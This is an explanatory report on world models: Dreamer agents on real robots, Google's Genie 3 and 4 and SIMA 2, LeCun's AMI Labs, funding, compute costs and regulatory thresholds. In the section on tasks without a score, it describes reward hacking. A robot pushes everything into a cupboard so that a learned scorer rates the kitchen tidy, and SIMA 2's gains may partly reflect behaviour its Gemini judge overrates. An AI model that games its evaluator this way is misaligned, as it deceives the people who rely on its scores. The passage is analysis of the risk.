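They would need video, but perhaps not much of it with recorded actions. The researchers trained one version of the Dreamer 4 world model on all the video but included the players' keystrokes for only 100 hours of it. On two measures of how closely its forecasts matched the real frames, this version achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement that all the keystrokes give. V-JEPA 2 likewise needed only 62 hours of robot recordings on top of its million hours of video.

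### Dreamer agents on real robots

The survey *World Models* (2026) credits DayDreamer with first showing that a Dreamer agent could learn entirely on physical robots. A four-legged robot learned to walk in one hour of real movement, without a simulator. Wang and colleagues cite a later system, MoDem-V2, that extended this kind of learning to handling objects.

*Flying on Imagination* (2026) tested four DreamerV3-style agents on a small drone that navigates with a depth camera. All four flew past five panels arranged much as in the training simulation. In an L-shaped corridor with unfamiliar obstacles, the agent trained on a single fixed layout failed and the three with more varied training succeeded. In another test, the drone flew without its sensors, relying on the world model's predictions, and came close to its goal without a collision. The prediction errors grew with the length of the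 forecast until the model received new sensor data.

Two papers from October 2026 apply the method to robot arms. *Dream to Remember* uses sequences predicted by DreamerV2 to teach a robot new tasks and to rehearse old ones so that it does not forget them. The study also tried a newer model, A2World, on tasks the model had not seen. A2World's predicted sequences often failed to reach the end of the task, so they were good enough for rehearsal but not for learning something new. *DreamFormer* reports results on a standard test of robot skills.

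No robot experiment approaches the scale of the Dreamer 4 experiment. Hafner and colleagues trained the Dreamer 4 world model on 180 hours of robot video, and people could steer the predicted arm to pick up objects and move a towel. But the researchers did not train a policy inside the model or control a real arm. No one has tested whether a robot could learn a long chore from recordings alone.

### A stored policy and a plan made on the spot

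LeCun wants to keep reinforcement learning to a minimum and have the agent plan when it acts, whereas DreamerV3 learns all its behavior from reward and chooses actions "without lookahead planning". But both designs include a learned critic and a policy, which in LeCun's 2022 proposal stores the results of earlier planning. The JEPA planners built so far have no critic, so Dreamer provides better evidence that this part of his design can work. In Minecraft, Dreamer's critic made a forecast of less than a second useful in a task that takes 20 minutes.

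A stored policy chooses actions faster than a planner does. Getting a diamond takes about 24,000 actions, and at V-JEPA 2's 16 seconds per action, the computation alone would take about four and a half days. Newer planners are much faster, but one that needs a second per plan would still be too slow for a game that runs at 20 actions a second.

A stored policy is slower to change. If the owner of a household robot decides that it must stay out of the nursery, a planner can apply the new rule to its next action. A Dreamer agent would have to practise again with a different reward, though it may not need new experience, because it can practise inside the world model it already has. In the basic design, nothing checks the agent's actions against the rule after this training, but researchers have built safety variants of Dreamer that train with such limits.

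DreamerV3 also outscored MuZero, which plans by searching before every move, across the 57 Atari games and used far less computation. The two systems differ in many other ways, and MuZero scored twice as high on some games, such as Asterix, so the result does not show that planning is useless.

A world model can also work alongside an existing policy. *DreamDojo* (2026) describes a robot world model, trained on videos of people, that can be used this way. Five saved versions of the policy propose actions, and the world model predicts the results so that the robot can choose among the actions. The same model can also estimate how good a policy is without running it on a robot. Over 20 scenes, the predicted success rates for different versions of a policy had a correlation of 0.995 with the real ones, although people had to judge from the generated video whether each attempt had worked.

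### Tasks without a score

Every diamond result depends on a program that detects when the player has picked up an iron ingot. No one has a similar program that detects when a kitchen is tidy. A world model lets an agent practice with less real experience, but each practice sequence still needs a score, and someone has to decide what earns it.

In addition to rewards, Dreamer 4 needed a long-range plan from people. The researchers divided the game into 20 tasks, and during the test they prompted the agent with a fixed list of 25 instructions, from collecting ten logs to mining for diamonds. An imitation-only version without task instructions made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of games, compared with 16.9% for the version that received them. Hafner and colleagues list finding such subgoals automatically as future work, which is much the same problem that LeCun left to his configurator.

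When a task has no score, an agent can learn from examples instead. *DreamFormer* (Kotb, Weber and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent when its predicted sequences resemble an expert's demonstration. The agent takes instructions in words and, unlike in ordinary imitation, can practise on its own mistakes. On CALVIN, a test of five tasks in a row, it completed 2.52 on average, against 2.34 for the closest comparable agent. Someone still has to demonstrate each task, though, and a reward for resembling the expert gives the agent little incentive to find a better method.

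Another way is to train a network to predict how people would judge a result, as developers do with language models. That brings back model exploitation in a worse form, because the policy gets billions of practice steps to find results that the network overrates. When a DreamerV3 agent wrongly predicts a diamond, returning to the real game soon corrects the prediction. But if the network wrongly scores a kitchen as tidy because the robot has pushed everything into a cupboard, returning to the real kitchen won't correct the score unless a person looks in the cupboard.

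LeCun's planner would have the same difficulty, since it needs a cost function or a picture of the goal. Harder games won't settle the question either. In the article that Scientific American reproduced, Jeff Clune, a co-author of VPT, names an even bigger target: killing the Ender Dragon, Minecraft's most fearsome creature. That would severely test long-range behaviour, but a program can easily check whether the dragon is dead.

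## Genie 3 and other generated worlds used to train agents

A Dreamer agent practises inside a model of the game or robot it will later control. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates a new world from each text prompt, so an agent could in principle practise in any world someone can describe. But a generated world does not come with a program that scores the agent, such as one that counts the diamonds it collects in Minecraft, and practice there helps only if the world behaves enough like the real one.

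### One frame after another

An ordinary video generator can work on a whole clip at once. An interactive one can't, because it doesn't know what the user will do next. It draws a frame, receives an action and draws the next frame from

p(next frame | all frames so far, action, text prompt)

TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) compares Genie 3 with a language model, which also feeds each output back in before producing the next one.

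Google DeepMind released Genie 3 with a blog post instead of a formal paper, so its exact design is unknown. Most leading video models draw their images by diffusion, according to Mei and colleagues. In training, developers add noise to real images in many steps, and a network learns to estimate the noise. One step changes a value x to

√(1 − β) x + √β ε

where ε is a random number and β sets the amount of noise. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, β is 0.36 (much larger than in practice) and ε is 1. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1. A network that correctly estimates ε as 1 can recover the original, since (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. Training reduces the squared error of this estimate. To draw a new frame, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in stages, guided by the earlier frames and the action.

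The earlier frames are also the model's only record of the world. If a user looks at the sky for too long, the frames still in memory show only sky, so the model has no record of which street to draw when she looks down. Willison (2024) found that an early model he tried created a new world whenever he looked straight up or straight down. He noted that Genie 2, announced in December 2024, at least partly solved this.

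Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that the model's visual memory reaches back as far as one minute. At 24 frames a second, a minute is 1,440 frames, which contain about 4 billion colour values at 720p (usually 1,280 by 720 pixels, with three values each). Video models usually compress their frames first, but Genie 3 still has only 42 milliseconds to produce each new frame. Small inaccuracies also accumulate, so Parker-Holder and Fruchter think generating a world frame by frame is generally harder than generating a complete video.

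### What Genie 3 and Genie 4 can do

A user moves through a Genie 3 world with keyboard commands and can type changes while it runs, such as adding rain or a new character. Observer's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 3, a Real-Time Virtual World Model* (2025) describes an industrial bakery where an agent has to approach a mixer or walk to the cooling racks, and a ski slope that a user can send a herd of deer across. These typed changes do not expand the range of actions an agent can perform, which Google lists as a limitation because it is narrow. An agent can walk up to the mixer, for example, but may not be able to repair it.

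The Genie team told a16z speedrun in *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds* that scenes with more movement tend to work less well because the motion fades. This is a drawback for training robots, which need to practise with things that move.

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3, on 27 October 2026. The table compares the two, using Google's announcement of Genie 3, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page and The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*.

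| | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Scene stays consistent for | About 1 minute | Up to 2 minutes |
| Length of a session | A few minutes | A few minutes |
| Sound | None | Speech, music and background noise |
| Unsolved problems Google lists | Interaction between several agents, accurate real places, legible text, few actions | Interaction between several agents, accurate real places, legible text, drifting details, accurate sound |

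The generated world now stays consistent for two minutes, twice as long as before, but Google still describes the length of a session in the same words. An agent can practise crossing a street or picking up a cup in two minutes. Clearing a table and loading a dishwasher takes longer, so plates the agent put away at the start might have changed by the end.

### Stored scenes and robot simulators

World Labs, the startup founded by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and since bought by the chipmaker AMD, turns two-dimensional images into interactive 3D worlds, as Observer reports. A program can store such a scene as millions of small coloured blobs, each with a position and size, and draw it from any angle. A chair in a stored scene is still there an hour later, even if the viewer has repeatedly turned away. But a developer has to add what happens when someone pushes the chair. Genie 3 can draw the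 chair sliding because it learned from video how pushed chairs tend to move. Parker-Holder and Fruchter therefore call its worlds more dynamic than those built on an explicit 3D representation. Of the 163 systems in the survey by Wang and colleagues, 25 reconstruct explicit scenes.

Robots need finer control than a keyboard gives. A command to walk forward is enough in a generated street, but a robot arm follows several exact numbers at each moment, and the simulator has to match them to the right frames. Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict 2.5 trains first on a large, general collection of video and then on robot recordings, according to *BWM* (2026). Another system, ABot-PhysWorld, converts each robot command into a map laid out like the image, which shows the video model where the action applies. *BWM* adds that these systems are expensive to build because they learn from such large collections.

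Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a driving simulator, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, which cites only Wikipedia for this. A simulator could show a car dangerous situations that are too rare or risky to collect on real roads.

### SIMA 2, a language model that plays games

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent for 3D games built around Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller language models. The agent receives video frames and an instruction, and writes text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. It can also write out its reasoning first. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it wrote that this meant the red house and walked there. SIMA 2 is a vision-language-action model and does not search through predicted futures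 before it acts.

The team trained SIMA 2 on recordings of people playing games, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. On games from its training, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1, which was not built on Gemini, and came close to experienced human players. In Minecraft, which SIMA 2 had not trained on, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 did so in two.

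Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in only 3.2% of the game tasks and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%, even though the team had worked hard on the prompts. These figures support LeCun's view that reading text and looking at pictures does not teach a system to act. But Flash-Lite learned to act after the team trained it on recorded play, without a separate component to forecast results, which is harder to reconcile with his claim.

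The training also weakened some of SIMA 2's other abilities, though the team had mixed in ordinary Gemini data to protect them. Compared with the original model, its scores fell by 8% in coding, 15% in mathematics and 20% in science. The team calls these losses modest, but they would matter in a robot also meant to be a capable assistant.

The team used Gemini to supply the missing score so that SIMA 2 could learn without people. One Gemini model proposes a task, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a recording of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 as a pass. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts. The team first tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was new to the agent. SIMA 2 initially passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and after several rounds of practice it passed all of them.

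The team then ran the process in worlds generated by Genie 3. SIMA 2 trained in cities, where one task was to find a lollipop in a sweet shop, and was tested in natural landscapes, where it had to find things such as a red mushroom. Its scores rose on almost all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks.

Gemini scored both the practice and the test, so some of the gain may come from behaviour that Gemini scores too highly. The team had checked the scoring instructions against human preferences, but only on a small set of recordings. ASKA provides a more independent check. When people directed the agent through the game after practice, it got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour. The game's own rules determine whether a shelter has been built. Genie 3 has no such rules, and most tasks there only required the agent to find its way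 to something.

### From generated worlds to real ones

Since Genie 3 generated both the cities and the landscapes, the experiment measured how well skills transfer from one kind of generated world to another. The SIMA Team presents robots as a future application and reports no tests on them. Google's robotics demonstration for Genie 4 shows a humanoid robot from Apptronik playing draughts in a virtual room, according to ynet's *כמו במטריקס, רק באמת*. The demonstration has no published success rate on a physical robot.

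The closest measured case is Dreamer 4, which got better at the real Minecraft by practising in a generated version. But its world model was trained on recordings of Minecraft itself, whereas a kitchen generated from a sentence isn't based on recordings of that particular kitchen.

The evidence is better for testing robots in generated video than for training them there. DreamDojo's predicted success rates for different versions of a robot policy closely followed the real ones. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, used Google's video generator Veo to evaluate the company's robot controllers. Testing requires less accuracy from a simulator than training does. A simulator that makes every cup slightly too easy to grip can still rank two policies correctly, but a policy that trains in it for long enough will learn a grip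 that drops real cups.

Robot developers can also use video models without training a policy inside them. *PrimeSim* (2026) describes generating extra demonstrations for a robot to copy and building a controller on the video model's internal representations. Mei and colleagues add that a video model can generate examples of failed attempts, which a robot can use to learn how to recover from failure. These uses still depend on the video accurately showing how objects behave.

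### Physics and what is out of view

Google says that Genie 4 simulates collisions and aerodynamics better than its predecessor, but neither model's announcement gives a physics score. One way to test the physics is to time a falling ball. A ball dropped from a height of h metres takes √(2h/g) seconds to land, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. From 2 metres, that is 0.64 seconds, or about 15 frames at Genie 3's speed. If the generated ball takes 20 frames, gravity in the scene is about 5.8 metres per second squared, or about 60% of the real value. Many viewers would not notice, but a robot that learned to catch in this world would close its hand about a fifth of a second too late to catch a real ball dropped from that height.

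More serious errors include objects that appear or vanish for no reason, collisions that go wrong, and identical actions that have different visible results at different times. Wang and colleagues, who list these errors, trace them to training that teaches models how scenes in videos usually look and change but doesn't guarantee that generated scenes follow physical laws. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* makes the same point with a ball rolling down a hill, which a model can draw convincingly without any knowledge of physics.

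Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4's generated Minecraft by having a person carry out tasks in it. The test is useful because the world must respond correctly to a whole series of actions, but it covered only one game with simple rules. Relatively few researchers work on the physics itself, which was a main contribution of only 17% of the 200 papers that Wang and colleagues surveyed, compared with 62.5% for controllability. These percentages measure research effort, not how good the models are.

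Even perfect-looking video lacks the queryable record of objects' states that a simulator normally provides. Suppose an agent puts a cup in a cupboard and closes the door. A conventional game engine still stores the cup's position, and a program can look it up. In a video model, the cup exists only in the earlier frames. If the agent comes back after those frames have dropped out of memory, the model will draw whatever such a cupboard usually contains. Wang and colleagues found that only 6 of the 163 systems they examined let a program query the state of objects or physical quantities while the simulation runs.

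This is realistic for the agent, since a household robot can't look up the position of a cup either. But it makes the agent harder to score. With a game engine, an evaluator can look up whether the cup is in the cupboard, but in a generated world another model has to judge from the video, as Gemini did for SIMA 2. If the video shows the cup incorrectly, that model has no other record to check it against.

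### The dispute over generating pixels

LeCun objects that predicting pixels wastes effort on details nobody can forecast. In Meta's robot trials, planning with Cosmos was much slower than planning with V-JEPA 2, which supports his objection. V-JEPA 2's planner compared 8,000 possible actions, each a quarter of a second long, before each movement. One copy of a generator that produces video in real time, as Genie 3 does, would need 8,000 × 0.25 = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, to show all of these actions.

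The computation needed to generate video matters much less in training. An agent that practises in Genie 3 takes one action at a time, so a generator that runs in real time is fast enough, and the agent doesn't need the generator after training. SIMA 2 also needs the pixels, because it takes in camera images and can't use the list of numbers that a JEPA predicts. Even unpredictable details such as the leaves are useful in training, because a robot has to learn to ignore them. LeCun's objection to using a video generator for planning is strong, but it therefore applies only weakly to training.

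Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, goes further and argues that generating pixels is the approach that will improve most. The Decoder quotes him describing Genie 3 as "bitter lesson pilled". The "bitter lesson" is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Genie 3 has no hand-made objects or lighting rules, and Fan says it becomes more capable with more data.

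Genie's record fits his view but does not establish it. Google doubled how long its generated worlds stay consistent, from one minute to two, in about 15 months. At that rate, reaching an hour would take about six more years, but with only two data points this is little more than a guess. Google has also not published how much data and computation went into each version, so outsiders can't tell whether the gain came from more data or a better design. Jack Parker-Holder, who helped lead the work on Genie 3, places the field where language models were in 2021, according to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*. He sees the greatest potential in teaching robots to deal with unpredictable human behaviour. That would be hard for these models, since interaction between several agents is listed as an unsolved problem for both Genie 3 and Genie 4.

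### Language models inside the simulator

Google combines language models and world models, the two approaches that LeCun sets against each other. In Genie 4, Gemini Omni helps make scenes look and behave realistically. Gemini 3.8 Flash monitors the scene, divides a task into steps and checks that each step has happened, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026). For the robot demonstration, Gemini 4 Argon, Google's leading language model, wrote a detailed plan, and Genie 4 received the steps as captions while it generated the scene. The Indian Express quotes Google DeepMind as calling "hybrid world models" a promising path. These would combine the structured reasoning of language models and code with simulation in pixels.

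ynet reports that Anthropic, another company that depends on language models, considered buying Decart, a startup that makes interactive world models, but dropped the plan.

In the SIMA 2 experiment, a language model controlled the agent, two others set the tasks and marked the results, and a video model supplied the world. The results suggest that the agent needed both its language model and its training on gameplay. SIMA 1, which was trained on recorded gameplay but didn't use Gemini, succeeded about half as often as SIMA 2. Gemini without gameplay training hardly succeeded at all. Gemini may not account for all of the improvement from SIMA 1 to SIMA 2, because the team also improved the training data and methods between the two versions.

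Suppose an agent like SIMA 2 eventually learns to do housework by practising in a successor to Genie. LeCun could point out that it needed a world model to learn. But the robot's controller would be an adapted language model that contains no world model and does not search over predicted results, and he claims that such a system cannot reach human-level AI. To test how much the generated worlds contributed, researchers could train a second copy of the agent for the same time in an ordinary game engine and compare the two in real kitchens.

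## AMI Labs and who would lead if world models won

Google DeepMind has the resources to develop language models and world models side by side. LeCun decided that Meta was no longer the right place for his kind of world model, and he left in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which works only on that kind.

### From Meta to AMI Labs

LeCun confirmed his departure on 18 November 2025. He had spent five years as founding director of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, and seven as chief AI scientist, according to *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025). At the RAISE Summit the following July, he said that Mark Zuckerberg had supported the world-model project, but that Meta's AI organisation had turned in 2025 to catching up on language models. French Tech Journal reports that the bigger problem was that he wanted to serve power plants, drug manufacturers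 and other industrial firms, which Meta does not sell to.

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), is based in Paris and has offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore. He is its executive chairman. The chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, founded and still chairs Nabla, a French company whose software writes medical notes from doctors' conversations with patients.

AMI set out to raise €500 million, about $586 million, and in March 2026 announced that it had raised $1.03 billion. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) gives the valuation as $3.5 billion before the new money. The investment brought that to $4.53 billion, so the investors bought about 23% of the company. AMI was less than three months old and, according to heise's *World model instead of LLM*, had twelve employees.

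SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026) reports that the venture firms Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital and HV Capital led the round with Jeff Bezos's investment office. Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota also invested. Meta did not, though it has discussed using AMI's models in its smart glasses. LeCun says about 40% of the investors are European, 33% American and 27% Asian. AMI has no office on the US west coast or in China, which he calls deliberate "for now".

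AMI Labs lists its intended markets as industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare. Nabla will get first access to its models. LeCun told Wired in March that the first models would come "quickly", while LeBrun warned that commercial uses could take years. So far LeBrun's warning looks more accurate. In September, Michael Rabbat, who heads AMI's world-model work, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch report.

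AMI's public output has been papers and research code. The clearest example is H-JEPA, the hierarchical planner that Zhang and colleagues released with its code in October, because all five authors list AMI as an affiliation.

French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) also credits AMI with RoboJEPA, a much larger model published the same week. But *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) states that the researchers did the work at Meta, so Meta still had the largest JEPA predictor almost a year after LeCun left. One of the paper's three senior authors, Mahmoud Assran, has since joined AMI in Montreal.

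### The other companies, and the money

| Organisation | Known money and staff | Main world-model work |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs, Paris | $1.03 billion raised; 12 staff in March 2026 | H-JEPA |
| World Labs, US | $1 billion raised in February 2026; about 70 staff | Marble and Atlas, which generate 3D scenes |
| Odyssey, US | $310 million raised in June 2026 | Odyssey-3, an interactive simulator |
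| Runway, US | Over $100 million of annual recurring revenue added in one quarter | Video generators; Praxis-1, a robot model |
| Google DeepMind | Not disclosed for world models | Genie, Veo and SIMA |
| Nvidia | Not disclosed for world models | Cosmos |
| Meta | Not disclosed for world models | V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA |
| MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi | Not disclosed | PAN 2, which predicts video from a scene and a written action |

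The Odyssey figure comes from the business site Inc. Russia (2026), which names Amazon and AMD's venture arm among the investors. The Runway figure deserves some caution because it comes from *Runway*, which Germanidis, the company's co-chief executive, wrote for a newsletter that Runway sponsors.

In September 2026 AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares, and it expects to complete the deal by the end of the year, according to CNA's *AMD to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs in $8.2 billion bet*. That is about $117 million per employee. Li said the company's ambitions had come to need far more computing, as Asianet Newsable's *AMD Bolsters AI Vision With $8.2B Acquisition Of Fei-Fei Li’s World Labs* reports. She will become AMD's chief scientist.

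Ineffable Intelligence, a London startup founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, is making only partly the same bet. Silver expects agents to become highly capable through reinforcement learning from their own experience. Such an agent might learn a world model, as Dreamer does, but it could also learn a policy directly, without a separate component that predicts results.

These sums are small compared with spending on language models. AMI, World Labs and Odyssey raised a combined $2.34 billion in the rounds listed here, while OpenAI's March 2025 round alone was for up to $40 billion, 17 times as much. The comparison understates total spending on world models, because Google, Nvidia and Meta fund their research from much larger budgets. But if world models came to need training as expensive as that of language models, independent labs would have little money to match those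 companies.

### How much computation a world model needs

Training has taken little compute so far, at least for JEPAs. For RoboJEPA, Zholus and colleagues kept V-JEPA 2.1, an improved video encoder, fixed and trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters. Each run used between 2 × 10¹⁹ and 9.5 × 10²² computing operations. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for its language model Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 400 times as many as the largest RoboJEPA run. If the biggest language-model runs have kept growing about fivefold a year since then, the gap is now more than 10,000-fold. Most developers of the leading models no longer publish the figure, so this estimate is rough.

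If a rented AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a dollar buys 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. At that rate, the largest RoboJEPA run would cost about $130,000, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. These estimates exclude failed experiments and salaries, and the RoboJEPA figure also excludes the earlier training of the encoder. Even so, AMI could afford several runs, each a thousand times larger than RoboJEPA's largest.

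It is less clear that a larger run would help. The researchers fitted their models' forecasting errors to the formula

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

where C is the training computation and E is a floor that extra computation cannot lower. A, α and γ set how quickly the error approaches the floor. With the values they give for the test on real robot recordings, the largest run has an error of about 0.223 and the floor is 0.218. A hundred times more computation would reduce the error by only about 2%. They had trained repeatedly on the same recordings, and they conclude that further progress will probably need more, and more varied, recordings of robots interacting with things.

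Changing the training method lowered the floor. The researchers first trained the models on forecasts two steps long. When they extended the forecasts to ten steps at the end of training and added sharper images, the models made better long forecasts and planned better around obstacles. Harder tasks still required more computation. In simulation, models could move the robot's hand to a target after about 10²⁰ operations, but none could push an object towards a target until about 10²².

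By contrast, World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) claims that the company's generator keeps improving with more training compute, and the company expects this to continue. If both findings hold, owning chips would be a larger advantage in generating worlds than in building JEPAs.

### Video, robot fleets and factory data

RoboJEPA's training set combined 23 public collections with 15,022 hours of video. More than half of those hours came from AgiBot World, released by the Shanghai robot maker AgiBot, so a Chinese company supplied most of the video for an American company's largest JEPA predictor. *From Words to Worlds*, a trade report by Shimel (2026), devotes a chapter to China's advantage in physical data. Chinese companies depend on American technology too. Emergent's *World Models AI* lists the Chinese carmaker XPENG among the users of Nvidia's Cosmos.

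Public robot collections are small enough that one company with a fleet could overtake them quickly. RoboJEPA's recordings include 6,692 hours of robot actions, and a thousand robots working seven hours each would record more than that in a day. But the fleet's recordings could be less varied than RoboJEPA's data, which came from 12 kinds of robot. If all thousand robots spent the day moving the same kind of box, a model would learn little from their recordings about cloth, doors or glass.

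Sacra's *AMI's Research-First Slows Data* argues that AMI could fall behind its competitors. Skild, which already sells robot software, earns money and collects new data from each installation, while AMI is still doing research. This is a serious disadvantage for AMI if customers let suppliers keep the data, but a drug manufacturer might well refuse.

Factory data could be AMI's best chance of an advantage that larger rivals cannot copy. Readings from inside a chemical plant are not public, and the plant's owner can choose who trains on them. A model of how temperature, pressure and flow respond to each valve would also be useful without a robot. AMI's shareholders include Toyota and Samsung, which run large factories, but an investment does not oblige either company to share its data. A model trained in one plant would also need to work in others, or AMI would have to start almost from scratch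 with each customer.

Other companies are betting that they can avoid most of the shortage of robot data. Runway trains on general video first and adds robot data later. Odyssey claims its model learned to control several robot arms from a few dozen hours of demonstrations, about as little robot data as V-JEPA 2 needed. If that little robot data is enough, the advantage shifts to companies with the most video, such as Google, which owns YouTube.

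Ideas might still matter more than any of these inputs. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne*, reports on a study published on 29 October in which LeCun and Balestriero claim that a small model with suitable training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. Such a model would not necessarily plan better, and other groups still have to test the claim. Even if it holds, the inventors would have only a short lead because their method is published.

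### Newcomers or the existing giants

LeCun told the RAISE audience that Silicon Valley companies cannot turn away from language models because they fear falling behind one another, and that "Europe has not lost that race". His own departure from Meta is evidence of that pressure. But Meta still trained RoboJEPA, Google released Genie 4 and Nvidia built Cosmos, so these companies can build world models without abandoning language models.

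To lead, a European or Asian newcomer would need a method that rivals would take years to reproduce, or data they cannot get. AMI has some claim to such a method because its founders developed much of the JEPA research, but most of that research is public and many of LeCun's former colleagues still work at Meta. Sacra's *AMI Labs* points out that Meta's free releases could also lower the price of what AMI hopes to sell. Exclusive industrial data looks like the more durable advantage, though AMI has not announced any.

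Language models offer a precedent for both outcomes. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of them, in 2017. OpenAI then used it to build the first mass-market product, so a newcomer overtook the inventor, but it needed billions of dollars from Microsoft to do so. AMI's position also differs from OpenAI's, because AMI's founders published the idea and another company could build the product.

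The sale of World Labs suggests what may happen if costs rise. World Labs had a billion dollars, a product and a famous founder, and still decided it needed a chipmaker. Nvidia has covered both outcomes, with shares in AMI, a stake in World Labs before the sale, and its own models. If world models replaced language models, the most likely leaders in generated worlds would therefore be companies that already lead in AI. The lead in robots and factories is more open, and a Chinese robot maker with a large fleet is at least as likely to take it as a Paris research company like AMI.

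### What regulators would see

Governments use training computation as an early sign that a model may be powerful. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which subjects it to extra safety duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use a lower threshold, 10²³, to help decide which models are general-purpose.

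| Rule | Threshold, in operations | Largest RoboJEPA run as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines: general-purpose model | 10²³, plus a test of what the model generates | 95% |
| EU AI Act: presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 0.95% |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act: frontier model | 10²⁶ | 0.095% |

RoboJEPA is only 5 × 10²¹ operations short of the lowest threshold, 10²³. The Commission counts earlier training that contributes to a model's abilities, so the computation used to train the encoder would also count and could take RoboJEPA past the threshold.

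But the guidelines also require that the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. A JEPA does neither, because it outputs representations. Zholus and colleagues trained a separate decoder that turns RoboJEPA's forecasts into video, but the forecasts start from camera images and robot commands, not text, so RoboJEPA would fail this part of the test even with the decoder. Genie 4 and Atlas turn text into images or video, so they would pass, and would count as general-purpose if they also exceeded 10²³. The rules could therefore cover models that only generate images or video without covering one that controls a robot arm.

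The guidelines describe this test as indicative. In exceptional cases, a model that fails it can still count as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of distinct tasks well, which is how the Act defines the category. The Act's preamble adds that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. RoboJEPA has eight billion. But the guidelines' examples of models outside the category include narrow ones that simulate physical systems, and a company could argue that moving objects with a robot arm is one narrow field. A world model that ran robots, chemical plants and cars would be much harder to describe that way. The Commission could then treat it as general-purpose, but would have to justify the exception.

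California's definition covers models trained on broad data, designed for general outputs and adaptable to many tasks, whether or not they use text. A large JEPA might satisfy it, but the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would be harder to meet. If the largest JEPA runs grew fivefold a year from RoboJEPA's level, they would pass 10²⁵ in late 2029 and 10²⁶ in early 2031. SB 53's fullest duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which includes Meta but would exclude a research company without a product.

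Since RoboJEPA's abilities appeared between 10²⁰ and 10²² operations, a world model could become very capable in the physical world without reaching these thresholds. Regulators would then first encounter it in a product. The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI used as a safety component in machinery or medical devices, however much computation went into it. Those rules could cover much of what AMI plans to sell, but only after someone had decided to put the model into a machine.

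### Who can build one once the models are public

Meta has released the trained weights for every RoboJEPA checkpoint, along with the code for training the model and running it on robots. MBZUAI released PAN 2's weights and training code in November under a licence that permits commercial use, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). Nvidia's Cosmos and Runway's Praxis-1 are also open. World Labs says it is committed to open models, as Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* notes, but customers have to request early access to Atlas. AMI promises open publications and open source on its website, but TechCrunch reported in March that the company would open only some of its technology.

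A government would have few ways to limit who could build such systems. It cannot recall published weights. Restrictions on chip exports can slow a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but a run that costs $130,000 needs only 1,000 chips for about three days, and many universities and small companies could rent them. The EU AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, so even a model that met the definition of general-purpose might have to disclose less.

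LeCun regards this as a benefit. He worries that a few American or Chinese companies will control the systems through which people get their information, and he supports Project Tapestry, which would let countries train a shared model on their own data and computers while exchanging only the model's parameters. The project would make oversight harder, since no single data centre would do all the training and there might be no single company responsible for the result. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reports that in November LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers of open models in order to keep control. Amodei denies that Anthropic has ever sought a ban. He is concerned that developers can no longer monitor a model's use, withdraw access or change what it will do after releasing it.

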